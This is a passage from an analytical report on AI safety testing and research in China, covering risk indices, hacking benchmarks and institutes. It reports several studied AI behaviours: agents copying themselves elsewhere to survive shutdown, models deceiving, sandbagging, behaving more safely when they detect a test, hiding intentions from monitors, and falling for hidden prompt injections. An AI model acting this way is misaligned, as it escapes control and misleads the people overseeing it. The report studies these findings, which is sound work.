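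That report also found that the highest Risk Index reached by any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The riskiest model so far sets each of these highs, so they can't fall even if most developers improve.

The results for individual developers didn't divide neatly by country:

- OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models had consistently low Risk Indices in all four areas.
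- DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax had early spikes in hacking, biological and chemical risk, followed by declines.
- Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply in biological risk.
- xAI's Grok rose sharply in loss-of-control risk.

The declines at DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax are encouraging because they suggest that Chinese developers can reduce these risks while releasing new models. But many developers still had weak safeguards. On one test of harmful biology questions, only 15% of all the models refused more than 80% of the questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%. Only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting jailbreaks.

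Open-weight models were about as capable and as safe as closed ones overall, although the best models were mostly closed. This matters for comparing countries because so many Chinese models are open-weight. Releasing the weights could still cause harm, since a safety test of the original model doesn't cover modified copies.

Concordia AI reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, while loss-of-control safety had stagnated. The stagnation is worrying because companies are giving agents more to do on their own. The improvement on misuse makes sense, since developers can fairly easily train a model to refuse harmful questions more often. It is harder to know what training would stop a model from deceiving its users or getting round its controls.

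Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform at the World AI Conference in July 2026. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The increase in the indices is much larger than the 17% to 50% in the first report. Some of it could come from changes in the platform, so it's safer not to treat the two sets of figures as one series. But a large rise is plausible even with better refusals, because models quickly became better at hacking over the same period.

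The Monitor is probably weakest at assessing loss of control. Concordia AI treats dishonesty as an early warning sign, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or mislead people about its actions. Only four models scored above 80 out of 100 for honesty in the first report, and 30% scored below 50. But a model could answer honestly in a test and still break out of a sandbox when working as an agent, or do badly on the test and never cause trouble. The tests also can't show whether a company would delay a release after a bad result.

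Concordia AI is Chinese, so its results are harder to dismiss as Western standards applied to Chinese companies, although it used some of the same international benchmarks as Western researchers.

### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT's best-known results come from its July 2025 assessment of 15 open-source coding models. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Z.ai's GLM models, and two were DeepSeek's, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. CAICT published the full results that November.

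The tests covered both malfunction and misuse. A coding model malfunctions if it writes faulty code or invents something that doesn't exist, and someone misuses it by having it write malware. CAICT tried three kinds of task: writing code from a description, rewriting existing code, and explaining code in words. It then placed each model in one of four risk levels:

| Risk level | Number of models |
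|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

The most serious problems appeared when models wrote code from a description. People without expertise could get working attack code in about a third of attempts, and nearly a tenth of the outputs could do real harm unchanged. Models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced attacks on their safeguards. When asked to rewrite code for a malicious purpose, they resisted a little over half the time. AI Safety in China noted in its summary that explaining code seemed less open to misuse.

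CAICT, a Chinese state body, published these bad results in a report where it warned of automated, large-scale cyberattacks. The results suggest that Chinese testers care about more than political content, although CAICT wrote that Chinese evaluations concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks and malicious intentions.

CAICT didn't name the two models it rated high-risk. They could be the only two DeepSeek models it tested, or two of Alibaba's nine. Anonymity may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it prevents customers from using the results to choose a safer model and outsiders from checking whether the developer of a high-risk model has fixed it. The combined rating also makes it hard to tell a model that writes bad code from one that is too willing to write malware.

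CAICT doesn't always keep models anonymous, though. It named DeepSeek's R1 in another test, carried out with Ant Group. They found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new type of content security risk. A company that filters only a model's final answers could miss such material. CAICT also reported that harmful outputs from an unnamed Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 rose by 200% when testers tried to induce them.

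In February 2026 CAICT released AI Safety Benchmark 2.0, which expanded the tests it had started in 2024. The original benchmark covered harmful content, resistance to attacks and the safety of applications. CAICT added tests for frontier safety, which includes deception, self-awareness, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also added tests for agents and for sectors such as energy, finance and transport.

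CAICT's stated scope now includes most of what Concordia AI does, but its early results covered much less. Its ties to the AIIA help it bring companies into its tests. In the first quarter of 2026, CAICT tested agents that run on personal devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many didn't reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

CAICT invited companies to register for another round in June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publicise results. It planned to test coding models, AI smartphones and automated security work by agents, among other things. According to Concordia AI, the test categories for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the risks in the new benchmark, and it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest. CAICT doesn't seem to have published frontier-safety results for named models since then.

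Companies choose whether to register, so they could enter only products they expect to do well. Certificates would then help the companies that pass to advertise, but would be a poor guide to the industry as a whole.

### Is the gap mostly the lead of a few American companies?

The Future of Life Institute calls inadequate safety a global problem, noting that one American, one Chinese and one European company received failing grades. If that's right, the difference between America and China is mostly that two or three American companies are ahead of the rest.

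Most of the gap between the American and Chinese companies in the index comes from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The five American companies average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the American average falls to 0.99, and about three-quarters of the gap disappears. Leaving out only Anthropic and OpenAI removes less than half of it, so the finding depends on including Google DeepMind, a London lab that belongs to Google.

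Only OpenAI and Anthropic have a lead in Concordia AI's first report, because only their GPT and Claude families had low risk indices throughout. Its results are consistent with the institute's grades for current harms, where Z.ai and Alibaba were graded slightly below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and above Meta and xAI. The gap between countries is much wider on risk assessment and safety frameworks, but reviewers graded these mostly by reading what companies had published, so some of the gap reflects differences in openness, although it is impossible to say how much.

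The claim is a fair description, but it can make the Chinese position sound better than it is because it leaves out the three best American companies, which make many of the world's most capable models. Z.ai, the highest-scoring Chinese company, scored less than half as much as Google DeepMind. Only two American companies remain in the comparison, and one of them, Meta, scored higher than every Chinese company.

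Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks, but reviewers gave little credit for weak ones. They considered xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding and gave the company a D, one step above the D- they gave Z.ai and Alibaba, which had no framework.

The leading companies are ahead of the rest, but their scores are still low. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of 12 developers and found that a company that adopted every leading practice among its peers would score only 54%, three times the median. A Chinese developer trying to catch up could copy many of these practices from published documents, but it would still need to do the testing and give someone the power to stop a release.

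National rules can't fully explain the scores. xAI and Anthropic scored differently under the same US federal law, and Mistral scored worst of all even though it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Individual companies clearly have a lot of choice. But the index covers only three Chinese companies, so it's hard to separate the effect of Chinese regulation, which the reviewers emphasised, from the decisions of a few executives. Grading ByteDance, Tencent and Moonshot would help more than grading the same three again.

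## What safety research do state-backed labs and universities do?

China's public research institutes publish a good deal about frontier risk, though its companies publish little. Researchers at Shanghai AI Lab, Peking University and Fudan University test models for deception, hacking and self-copying, using methods that would be familiar to safety researchers in London or San Francisco. Their output has grown quickly since 2023, but there are few documented cases of it changing a product.

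### The 45-degree principle

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, introduced the best-known idea in Chinese AI safety at the 2024 World AI Conference. He argued that a model's capability and safety should rise together, along a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. A developer that makes its models much more capable without making them safer falls below the line.

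Researchers from the lab and Tsinghua University expanded the idea that December in a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024). They proposed five progressive levels of trustworthiness for highly capable AI, covering perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration.

The principle suits a country that wants both AI growth and control over AI, because researchers can use it to ask for more safety work without asking anyone to build less. Labenz found it useful. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he judged that China is visibly below the line today, and people in the field there didn't much dispute this.

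A slope is only meaningful if the two axes have comparable units, and nobody has agreed on a unit for either. Suppose a model's score on a hacking benchmark rises from 40 to 60, while the share of harmful requests it refuses rises from 70% to 80%. Capability has gone up by 20 points and safety by 10, so the model seems to have fallen below the line. But a developer could pick an easier safety benchmark, on which the same model gained 20 points, and say the model was exactly on the line.

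The principle also doesn't define how much capability is too much. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen might be unacceptable even if its safety scores had kept pace. A developer that admits to being below the line could slow down, or it could carry on and hire a few more safety researchers. To choose between these, it would need specific limits as well as the general aim of keeping safety in step with capability.

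### Shanghai AI Lab's framework

The lab set out such limits in its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which it published with Concordia AI in July 2025 and has since updated to version 1.5. AI45Lab's *Publications* page, which carries the lab's safety reports, lists six parts. They work roughly as follows:

1. The developer identifies the risks. The framework has four broad categories, including misuse, loss of control and systemic risk.
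2. It sets thresholds. A red line is an outcome that nobody should accept, and a yellow line is a concrete scenario that could lead to one, so crossing it serves as an early warning.
3. It analyses how the harm could come about, looking at where the model runs, who or what poses the threat, and which ability makes the harm possible. For hacking, these might be an agent with internet access, a criminal gang and the skill to write working attack code.
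4. It evaluates the model and assigns it to a green, yellow or red zone for each risk.
5. It applies mitigations to match. A green model can go into routine use with continuous monitoring. A yellow one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. For a red one, the developer has to suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.
6. It governs the whole process, which means deciding who is responsible for these steps and who checks them.

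The red zone makes this framework much stronger than the AIIA pledge, which never requires a company to stop. But the framework doesn't bind DeepSeek, Alibaba or anyone else who hasn't adopted it. A developer that did adopt it would also have to decide how much evidence is enough to conclude that a model has crossed a line, and the lab's own tests show how hard that can be.

### The 2025 tests: no red lines crossed

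In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Shanghai AI Lab applied the framework to 18 models. Eight were Chinese, all from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral. The lab ran part of the testing on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

| Risk area | Where the models ended up |
|---|---|
| Hacking | All below the yellow line |
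| Uncontrolled AI research | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, several reasoning models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Most green, several reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
| Collusion between agents | No zone assigned |

"Uncontrolled AI research" here means a model seems to pursue its developers' goal while secretly working towards another. No model crossed a red line in any area. In its overall findings, the lab reports yellow-line results by type of model and doesn't name the models that crossed that line.

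The biological result is the least reassuring. The lab tested models' ability to correct errors in laboratory protocols, their knowledge of dangerous agents and whether they refused to share it. It could not rule out the risk, and concluded that it would need to study in more detail how an attack might happen before it could say more. A developer using the framework would still have to choose between a routine and a controlled release. On a cautious reading, most of the models would need tighter controls, including open-weight ones that anyone could already download.

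The lab also found that safety scores for hacking, persuasion and collusion had gradually declined in newer models, which is the opposite of what Zhou's principle calls for.

Elmgren and colleagues considered the framework and the tests a significant step forward, because Chinese researchers had done little research on risks like strategic deception. They also wrote in October 2025 that Chinese work on evaluations and safeguards was still far less developed than American and British work.

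### The 2026 update

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), also at Shanghai AI Lab, updated the study in February with 13 newer models. Eight were Chinese, this time from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Z.ai, Tencent and Alibaba. DeepSeek wasn't on the main list, though its models appear in some experiments. The update covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but has no new tests of biological or chemical risk, where the first study had been least certain. Its overview table no longer has a column for zones, so it's hard to say whether the newer models have crossed any lines.

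The hacking test, PACEbench, has 32 challenges built around real software flaws. In 17 of them, an agent attacks one vulnerable machine. Seven involve several machines, often including harmless ones that waste the agent's time. In another five, the agent has to break into one machine to reach the next, and in the last three, the target is behind a modern firewall. Each model gets five attempts at each challenge. The four groups make up 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% of the overall score, in that order.

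| Model | One machine | Several machines | Chained attack | Firewall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
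| MiniMax-M2.1 | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

A high score here indicates greater risk, since it measures how well a model can attack. The two highest-scoring models were American, and most of the Chinese models scored close to Gemini 3 Pro or below it. No model finished the longest chained attack.

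The report by Liu and colleagues needed another proofread. They write that no model got past a firewall, but their table gives Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax a third of the marks for doing so. This matters because a single success would undermine their claim that current agents can't get past such defences. They also name ByteDance's Seed-OSS as the weakest model, though Kimi K2 and Grok-4 scored lower. Their conclusion that the threat from autonomous hacking was low looked wrong five months later, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

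The self-replication test is harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues told an agent that it was running as a service on a computer cluster and had to keep that service available. An automated process then kept shutting down copies of it. The agent could start more copies in the same place, where the process would remove them again, or set up a separate copy elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate copy in 70% of runs without extended reasoning and in 40% with it. DeepSeek-V3 did so in 50%, while most of the 21 model variants, all from 2025 or earlier, never did.

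Liu and colleagues describe this both as escaping an existential threat and as completing the task. I think the second description is better, because the agent had instructions to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and a human engineer might well have done the same. The test is decent evidence that some models can copy themselves without step-by-step guidance, but weak evidence of a drive to survive. Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved more worryingly, launching far more copies than it needed and still rarely solving the problem.

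Another experiment was more reassuring. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents read Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and rewrite the file containing their standing instructions. They then gave four models a file that a MiniMax agent had rewritten, and tested them on web pages with hidden malicious instructions. The attacks worked less often on all four. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate fell from 23% to 13%. The percentages suggest only about 30 test cases, so the smallest improvements probably amount to one case each. Moltbook was also unusually full of posts about safety, apparently because people had interfered with it, and agents might pick up worse habits elsewhere.

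The lab also tested some remedies. In one, an attacking agent looked for holes in a system and a defending agent patched them, which raised the success rate of repairs by over 30%. In another, the researchers trained two older Qwen models to resist manipulation, which cut the average shift in the models' opinions by 62% and 49%. Simple safety reminders worked much less well on agents that had learned bad shortcuts from their own past work. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might get more out of the models than they did, and that benchmarks only roughly measure how much a model helps a real person.

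### What university groups study

Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University is one of the most active safety research groups in China. In a 2025 study with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the group tried to make models less deceptive. During reinforcement learning, the model judges whether its own reasoning shows signs of deception, and that judgement becomes part of the reward. According to Concordia AI, the group built a benchmark with five kinds of deception, including flattery and deliberately underperforming, and reported that its method reduced deceptive behaviour by 43.8%.

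That's a large effect, but detected deception might also fall if the model only learned to hide its intentions, as in OpenAI's experiments with monitors. Testing the model on a kind of deception that the training didn't cover would help show whether it had become more honest.

A team at Fudan University under Yang Min, the dean of computer science, studied a related problem it calls "evaluation faking". The researchers wrote scenarios that hinted, subtly or openly, that the model was taking a safety test. They read the model's written reasoning for signs that it had detected the test, and checked whether it behaved more safely. Evaluation faking was more common in more capable models. If that finding holds up, it makes most of the safety scores in the previous section less reliable, because the models with the best scores may also be the best at recognising a test.

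Researchers disagree about whether a developer can make a model forget dangerous knowledge, which would be especially valuable for open-weight models. A team led by Zhang Min at the Harbin Institute of Technology's Shenzhen campus located the parts of a model that store useful knowledge, locked them, and trained the rest to become worse at producing harmful answers. The team claimed a three- to fourfold improvement in safety, with a loss of only about 0.15% in general usefulness. But in the same month, researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon found that many existing methods only suppress the knowledge, which comes back after a little retraining. I'd want evidence that the Harbin method still works after such retraining before relying on it.

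Tsinghua is a leading producer of safety research and governance work, hosts CnAISDA's offices, and opened an AI safety hub in July 2026. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is better known in this field for bringing people together. The US government put the academy on its Entity List in March 2025. The listing doesn't forbid ordinary scientific contact, but it probably makes American researchers nervous about such contact. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a frontier-risk benchmark that a newer Beijing institute under Zeng Yi built with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

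Much of this research closely follows Western work. Labenz lists Chinese papers on self-replication, deception and models' ability to recognise tests that closely resemble work at Palisade Research, Apollo Research and Anthropic. Zhou Bowen's R²AI paper cites the Guaranteed Safe AI agenda, a Western proposal for AI with provable safety properties, in its opening paragraph. The similarity makes results easier to compare across countries, and repeating a foreign result on Chinese models is useful. But Chinese researchers could also overlook the same problems as Western researchers. Labenz asked several people whether anyone was trying to base an AI's values on Confucian or other Chinese traditions, and found nobody who was.

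### Counting the papers

Concordia AI's database of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety shows output rising from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to between 50 and 60 a month by mid-2026, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Its host, Nathan Labenz, guesses that the English-speaking world produces between 50 and a few hundred a month.

In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI counted nearly 15 papers a month over the six months before May 2024. Output has grown about fourfold at most since then, which is still fast but much less than the tenfold rise since 2023. Eleven research groups wrote a substantial portion of the papers counted in that report.

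Anyone counting these papers has to decide which are Chinese and which are about frontier safety. The study from Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon could count as Chinese, American or both. Deciding what counts as frontier safety is harder. In one 2025 newsletter, Concordia AI listed papers on deceptive models alongside papers on harmful content in a model's reasoning and on false descriptions of images. Research on the last two topics could improve chatbots without adding much to what is known about catastrophic risk. A fairly small change in the criteria could change the monthly total a lot.

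Even a perfect count of papers would be a weak measure of effort. Liu and colleagues' report has 21 authors and covers five risk areas, but it would count the same as a short preprint that tests one jailbreak on one model. Many of the papers are unreviewed preprints. The count also leaves out unpublished work such as DeepSeek's tests for frontier risks. And if academics get promoted for publishing, they have a reason to split one project into several papers. I'd put more weight on how often other researchers reproduce the results or developers use them.

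### Does the research reach products?

The clearest recent link between safety research and a developer comes from outside the universities. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.ai published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Five of the contributors work for Concordia AI and three for Z.ai. The framework is much closer to what Z.ai promised in Seoul than anything the company was previously known to have published. Its value will depend mainly on whether Z.ai applies it to its next model and whether outsiders can check.

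State bodies have also worked with companies. CAICT and Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1, but it's unclear whether DeepSeek changed anything as a result. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a guide to securing AI agents that CAICT and Tencent Cloud released in March 2026. A cloud provider's guide has a decent chance of affecting real systems, because many customers run their agents on its platform.

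Shanghai AI Lab, like anyone else, can test an open-weight model without its developer's help, so including GLM-4.7 or Kimi K2 in a study does not show that Z.ai or Moonshot cooperated, or even read the results.

Research could reach far more companies through official standards. Zhou now leads TC260's working group on AI safety, and companies treat TC260's standards as requirements even when they're formally voluntary. Earlier, a preparatory document for the main generative AI security standard mentioned deception, self-replication, malware, and biological and chemical weapons. According to Concordia AI, the drafters removed the passage before publishing the draft, and it didn't return in the final version of April 2025. If it had stayed, every company filing a chatbot might now have to test for those risks, which would probably have had more effect than several hundred papers.

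Companies follow safety research, though not necessarily Chinese research. Labenz heard that one large Chinese technology company runs an agent that reads American AI safety discussions every day and writes a report on them.

Some of the Chinese research would be very useful to companies that release open weights. At an event around the 2026 World AI Conference, Labenz saw a presentation on confining dangerous knowledge to particular "experts", the specialised parts that make up many large models. A developer could then switch off those experts or remove them before publishing the weights. Labenz couldn't find a paper on the method afterwards, so outsiders can't yet check whether it works.

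### Testing with scarce computing power

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese organisations can buy. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that companies still train the most advanced Chinese models largely on foreign hardware, which they reach through partners abroad. Huawei's new system links 8,192 of the company's own chips to make up for each chip's weakness. Linking chips helps with training but does much less to reduce the cost of running a finished model.

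Safety testing mostly consists of running finished models, so that cost probably affects it. PACEbench, for example, allows each model five attempts at every challenge, with up to 80 steps per attempt on the simple ones and 150 on the rest, for a total of as many as 18,050 steps per model. A company like Alibaba could easily afford this, but a university group might not be able to afford to repeat it on ten very large models with several attack methods.

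The evidence that scarcity has held back safety research is indirect. Liu and colleagues left closed models out of their Moltbook experiment because of "practical constraints", which could mean cost, access or something else. They tested their defence against manipulation on models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion. Small models are fine for developing a method, but a defence that works on them may fail on a much larger one. Developers have the computers to test this, so the cheapest solution may be for them to lend university researchers time on their systems before a release.

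## Does China have an organisation devoted to long-term AI safety?

China probably has one, Concordia AI. Several larger bodies work on the same risks, but they belong to the state, have other main tasks or have no staff of their own. The common claim that China has no such organisation was nearly true a few years ago, and it is still defensible if the terms are defined strictly enough.

### Where the claim comes from

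An early form of the claim is implicit in the 2021 version of *China-related AI safety and governance paths*, a guide by 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that advises people on careers that might reduce large-scale risks. The guide suggested four "long-term-focused research groups", all British or American: the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. It listed Chinese organisations only in other categories, as companies, university labs and think tanks.

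In its guide, 80,000 Hours called the Chinese field "fairly early stage" and warned that people who weren't willing to leave China might struggle to find a mentor. Readers could easily conclude that China had no organisation devoted to long-term AI safety, though 80,000 Hours never wrote that. It also cited a 2020 survey of 49 Chinese AI researchers, in which 71% thought concern about AI safety in China was moderate and 6% thought it was significant. Some respondents may have been thinking of ordinary security. Even so, the survey suggests that interest in AI safety was less scarce in China than organisations working on it.

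Concordia AI already existed by then. In a conference talk in February 2022, one of its research analysts described growing interest in the subject. Two prominent scientists who advised the government, Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, had co-written an article in 2021 on the risks of artificial general intelligence. They drew on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and acknowledged that the topic got relatively little attention in China. The analyst added that many Chinese safety researchers worked on making models robust or interpretable, while fewer worked on alignment problems such as specifying an AI system's goals.

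Concordia AI was mostly teaching and translating at the time. It ran what it described as China's first lecture series on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The speakers were foreign researchers such as Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, and Concordia AI translated English-language work on alignment to publicise the series.

Lao Mein (2023), who writes from China, called Anyuan (Concordia AI's Chinese name) "the only significant AI safety group" in the country. The post, *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*, appeared in April 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. Lao Mein wrote that Anyuan did only field-building (recruiting people and spreading ideas), and that just one group was doing technical alignment research, funded entirely by its founder. Lao Mein saw no field after more than five years of attempts to build one.

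One reader objected that the post gave almost no evidence. Another reported that their interview about AI safety with a Chinese magazine got more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments, which shows some public interest but not that an organisation existed. Lao Mein did name one, however. In 2023 China therefore had at least one group working on long-term safety, though no significant group doing independent technical research on it.

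In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest (2024) made a more careful search for *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, looking for Chinese institutions that did similar work to the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. They reviewed English-language reporting, searched in Chinese on Google and Sogou, and looked through Chinese government websites. Their five most promising counterparts were CAICT, TC260, Shanghai AI Lab, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). None existed mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe. Elmgren and Guest also found a handful of new bodies with "AI safety" in their names but little activity so far. They looked only for institutions with government links, so they would have left out an independent group.

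The 2026 version of 80,000 Hours' careers guide, *China-related AI safety and governance*, mentions both CnAISDA and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, but it lists the same four Western organisations as research groups focused on the long term. This may be partly an oversight, since the guide's estimate of how many people were working on coordination between China and the West is still "as of 2021".

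### Four criteria

The answer depends on what counts as an organisation devoted to long-term AI safety. Four criteria capture what most people who make the claim seem to have in mind:

1. **Its main purpose is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI.** An organisation with several purposes can move its people to other work when a funder or a ministry asks.
2. **It has its own staff and budget.** Otherwise it has to borrow people from other institutions for every project, and the work stops when they get busy.
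3. **It works from mainland China.** Its staff can then meet Chinese engineers and officials regularly, and they know the rules and the companies at first hand.
4. **It is independent of AI developers and the state.** A developer has an obvious reason to play down the dangers of its own models, and a government that wants rapid growth may have one too.

The second and third criteria are mostly questions of fact. The first is more open to dispute, because a mission statement is easy to write and most organisations do several things. A strict reading would also exclude some Western groups. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute both study dangers other than AI, so neither exists mainly to prevent an AI catastrophe. It would be unfair to count these groups but exclude a Chinese institute for covering a similar mix of topics.

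People will disagree most about independence. Britain's AI Security Institute would fail this test because it is part of the government, although it does a great deal of work on catastrophic risk and its official status probably helps it get access to models. Independence is also harder to define in China. Elmgren and Guest cite research finding that the Communist Party has extensive control over universities' administration, staffing and research priorities, and that government bodies strongly influence businesses.

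Under a workable test, an organisation is independent if no developer or state body owns it, appoints its head or provides most of its money. Such an organisation might still avoid publishing something that would anger officials. But requiring complete freedom from state influence would rule out every organisation in China, so it wouldn't help distinguish between them.

### How the candidates compare

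| Candidate | Main purpose is preventing catastrophe | Own staff and budget | In mainland China | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Yes, on the evidence of its work | Yes | Yes | Probably, but it works closely with developers and state bodies |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Partly, alongside ethics | Probably | Yes | No |
| CnAISDA | Partly, alongside development | No sign of either in June 2025 | Yes | No |
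| Tsinghua's AI safety hub | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Yes | No |
| Safety centre at Shanghai AI Lab | Largely | Staff, but within the lab's budget | Yes | No |

### Concordia AI

Elmgren and Guest describe Concordia AI as a social enterprise working on AI safety and governance. A social enterprise pursues a social goal at least partly through business, but the label doesn't show whether Concordia AI is legally a company or a non-profit, or where its money comes from.

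Concordia AI's activities have changed a lot since Lao Mein's post. In March 2024, it began working with CAICT, through an AIIA committee, to collect good examples of how companies manage frontier risk, such as red-teaming, protecting model weights, preventing misuse, and Chinese equivalents of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety frameworks. Concordia AI's Kwan Yee Ng joined the writing team of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Concordia AI also hosted its own safety forum at the 2025 World AI Conference. It now tests models for dangerous capabilities and has written risk frameworks with Shanghai AI Lab and Z.ai.

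Nearly all of this work concerns severe risks from advanced AI, so Concordia AI meets the purpose criterion. A framework that sets out when a developer should stop is meant for future models too, and Concordia AI was promoting alignment research before ChatGPT came out. Both facts weaken the objection that it mostly deals with current models and their immediate successors, while long-term safety should include systems that nobody has built yet. Concordia AI also clearly has staff, since several of them worked on the Z.ai framework.

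Independence is Concordia AI's weakest point, because its influence depends on good relations with the organisations it might need to criticise. For example, it would be awkward for Concordia AI to report that one of Z.ai's GLM models was unusually dangerous a month after helping the company write a framework. No developer or ministry is known to control Concordia AI, though, and Elmgren and Guest didn't include it among their government-linked candidates. They treated it as a partner of CAICT and recommended Concordia AI's databases of Chinese safety research.

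Such partnerships are common in AI safety, and Western testing groups also need companies to cooperate with them. A list of Concordia AI's funders and paying clients, with amounts, would be better evidence of whether it is independent than anything it could write on the subject. If a large share of its income came from one developer, it would fail the fourth criterion.

### The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

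Several bodies in Beijing set up Beijing-AISI in September 2024, with Zeng Yi as its head. Its English abbreviation resembles those of the national AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues say that it plays a similar role for the Beijing municipality and seems to evaluate Chinese models. Its early projects were a system for assessing the ethics and safety of AI and a "Safe AI Foundation Model".

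Zeng's record is a strong reason to take the institute seriously on catastrophic risk. He signed the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has also warned the UN Security Council that advanced AI might cause human extinction. His institute has since released a benchmark for frontier risks.

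But Zeng is also a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where he also studies AI ethics and brain-inspired AI, and he sits on a national committee that helps shape AI governance. His institute likewise covers both ethics and catastrophic risks, so it is hard to say whether it meets the first criterion.

Suppose a hypothetical institute has 30 researchers, of whom ten study loss of control, ten study bias and privacy, and ten write ethical guidelines. Someone looking for a job in long-term safety should count it, because ten colleagues are a decent-sized team. But it is less clearly an organisation that will keep working on catastrophic risks when other topics become more popular, because its director could reassign those ten people without abandoning the institute's mission. That lasting commitment is closer to what "devoted to" means, so Beijing-AISI only partly qualifies.

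TC260 puts ethical risks and loss of control in the same category, so a Chinese institute that studies both may simply be following the official classification. Its stated purpose is therefore a poor guide to its priorities, and a breakdown of its staff and spending would be much more useful.

Beijing-AISI is not independent, however one judges its purpose, because it acts for a city government. That connection may help it influence policy, but it also makes it less likely to publish something embarrassing about a local company.

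Zeng also announced a separate Chinese AI Safety Network in June 2024. Its website was only in English and mainly linked to work its members had already done, so Elmgren and Guest doubted that the network was doing much. The network is easy to confuse with CnAISDA, whose Chinese name also includes the word for "network".

### CnAISDA

CnAISDA began as a response to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, which China attended. According to Singer and his co-authors, several well-connected Chinese experts then wanted a Chinese counterpart. In June 2024, Chinese panellists at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's annual conference publicly welcomed the idea. The following month, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, and rumours of a Chinese institute began to spread.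 Groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role.

The resulting network meant that the government did not have to choose a winner. It launched in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI summit. 80,000 Hours dates it to 2024, perhaps because Zeng had mentioned a network with almost the same name in a UN speech in September 2024.

CnAISDA's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. A more surprising member is CCID, which, like CAICT, is an institute under the industry ministry. CCID mostly supports industry bodies such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent the "development" in CnAISDA's name. Elmgren and colleagues point out that CnAISDA's official address and telephone number are both at Tsinghua.

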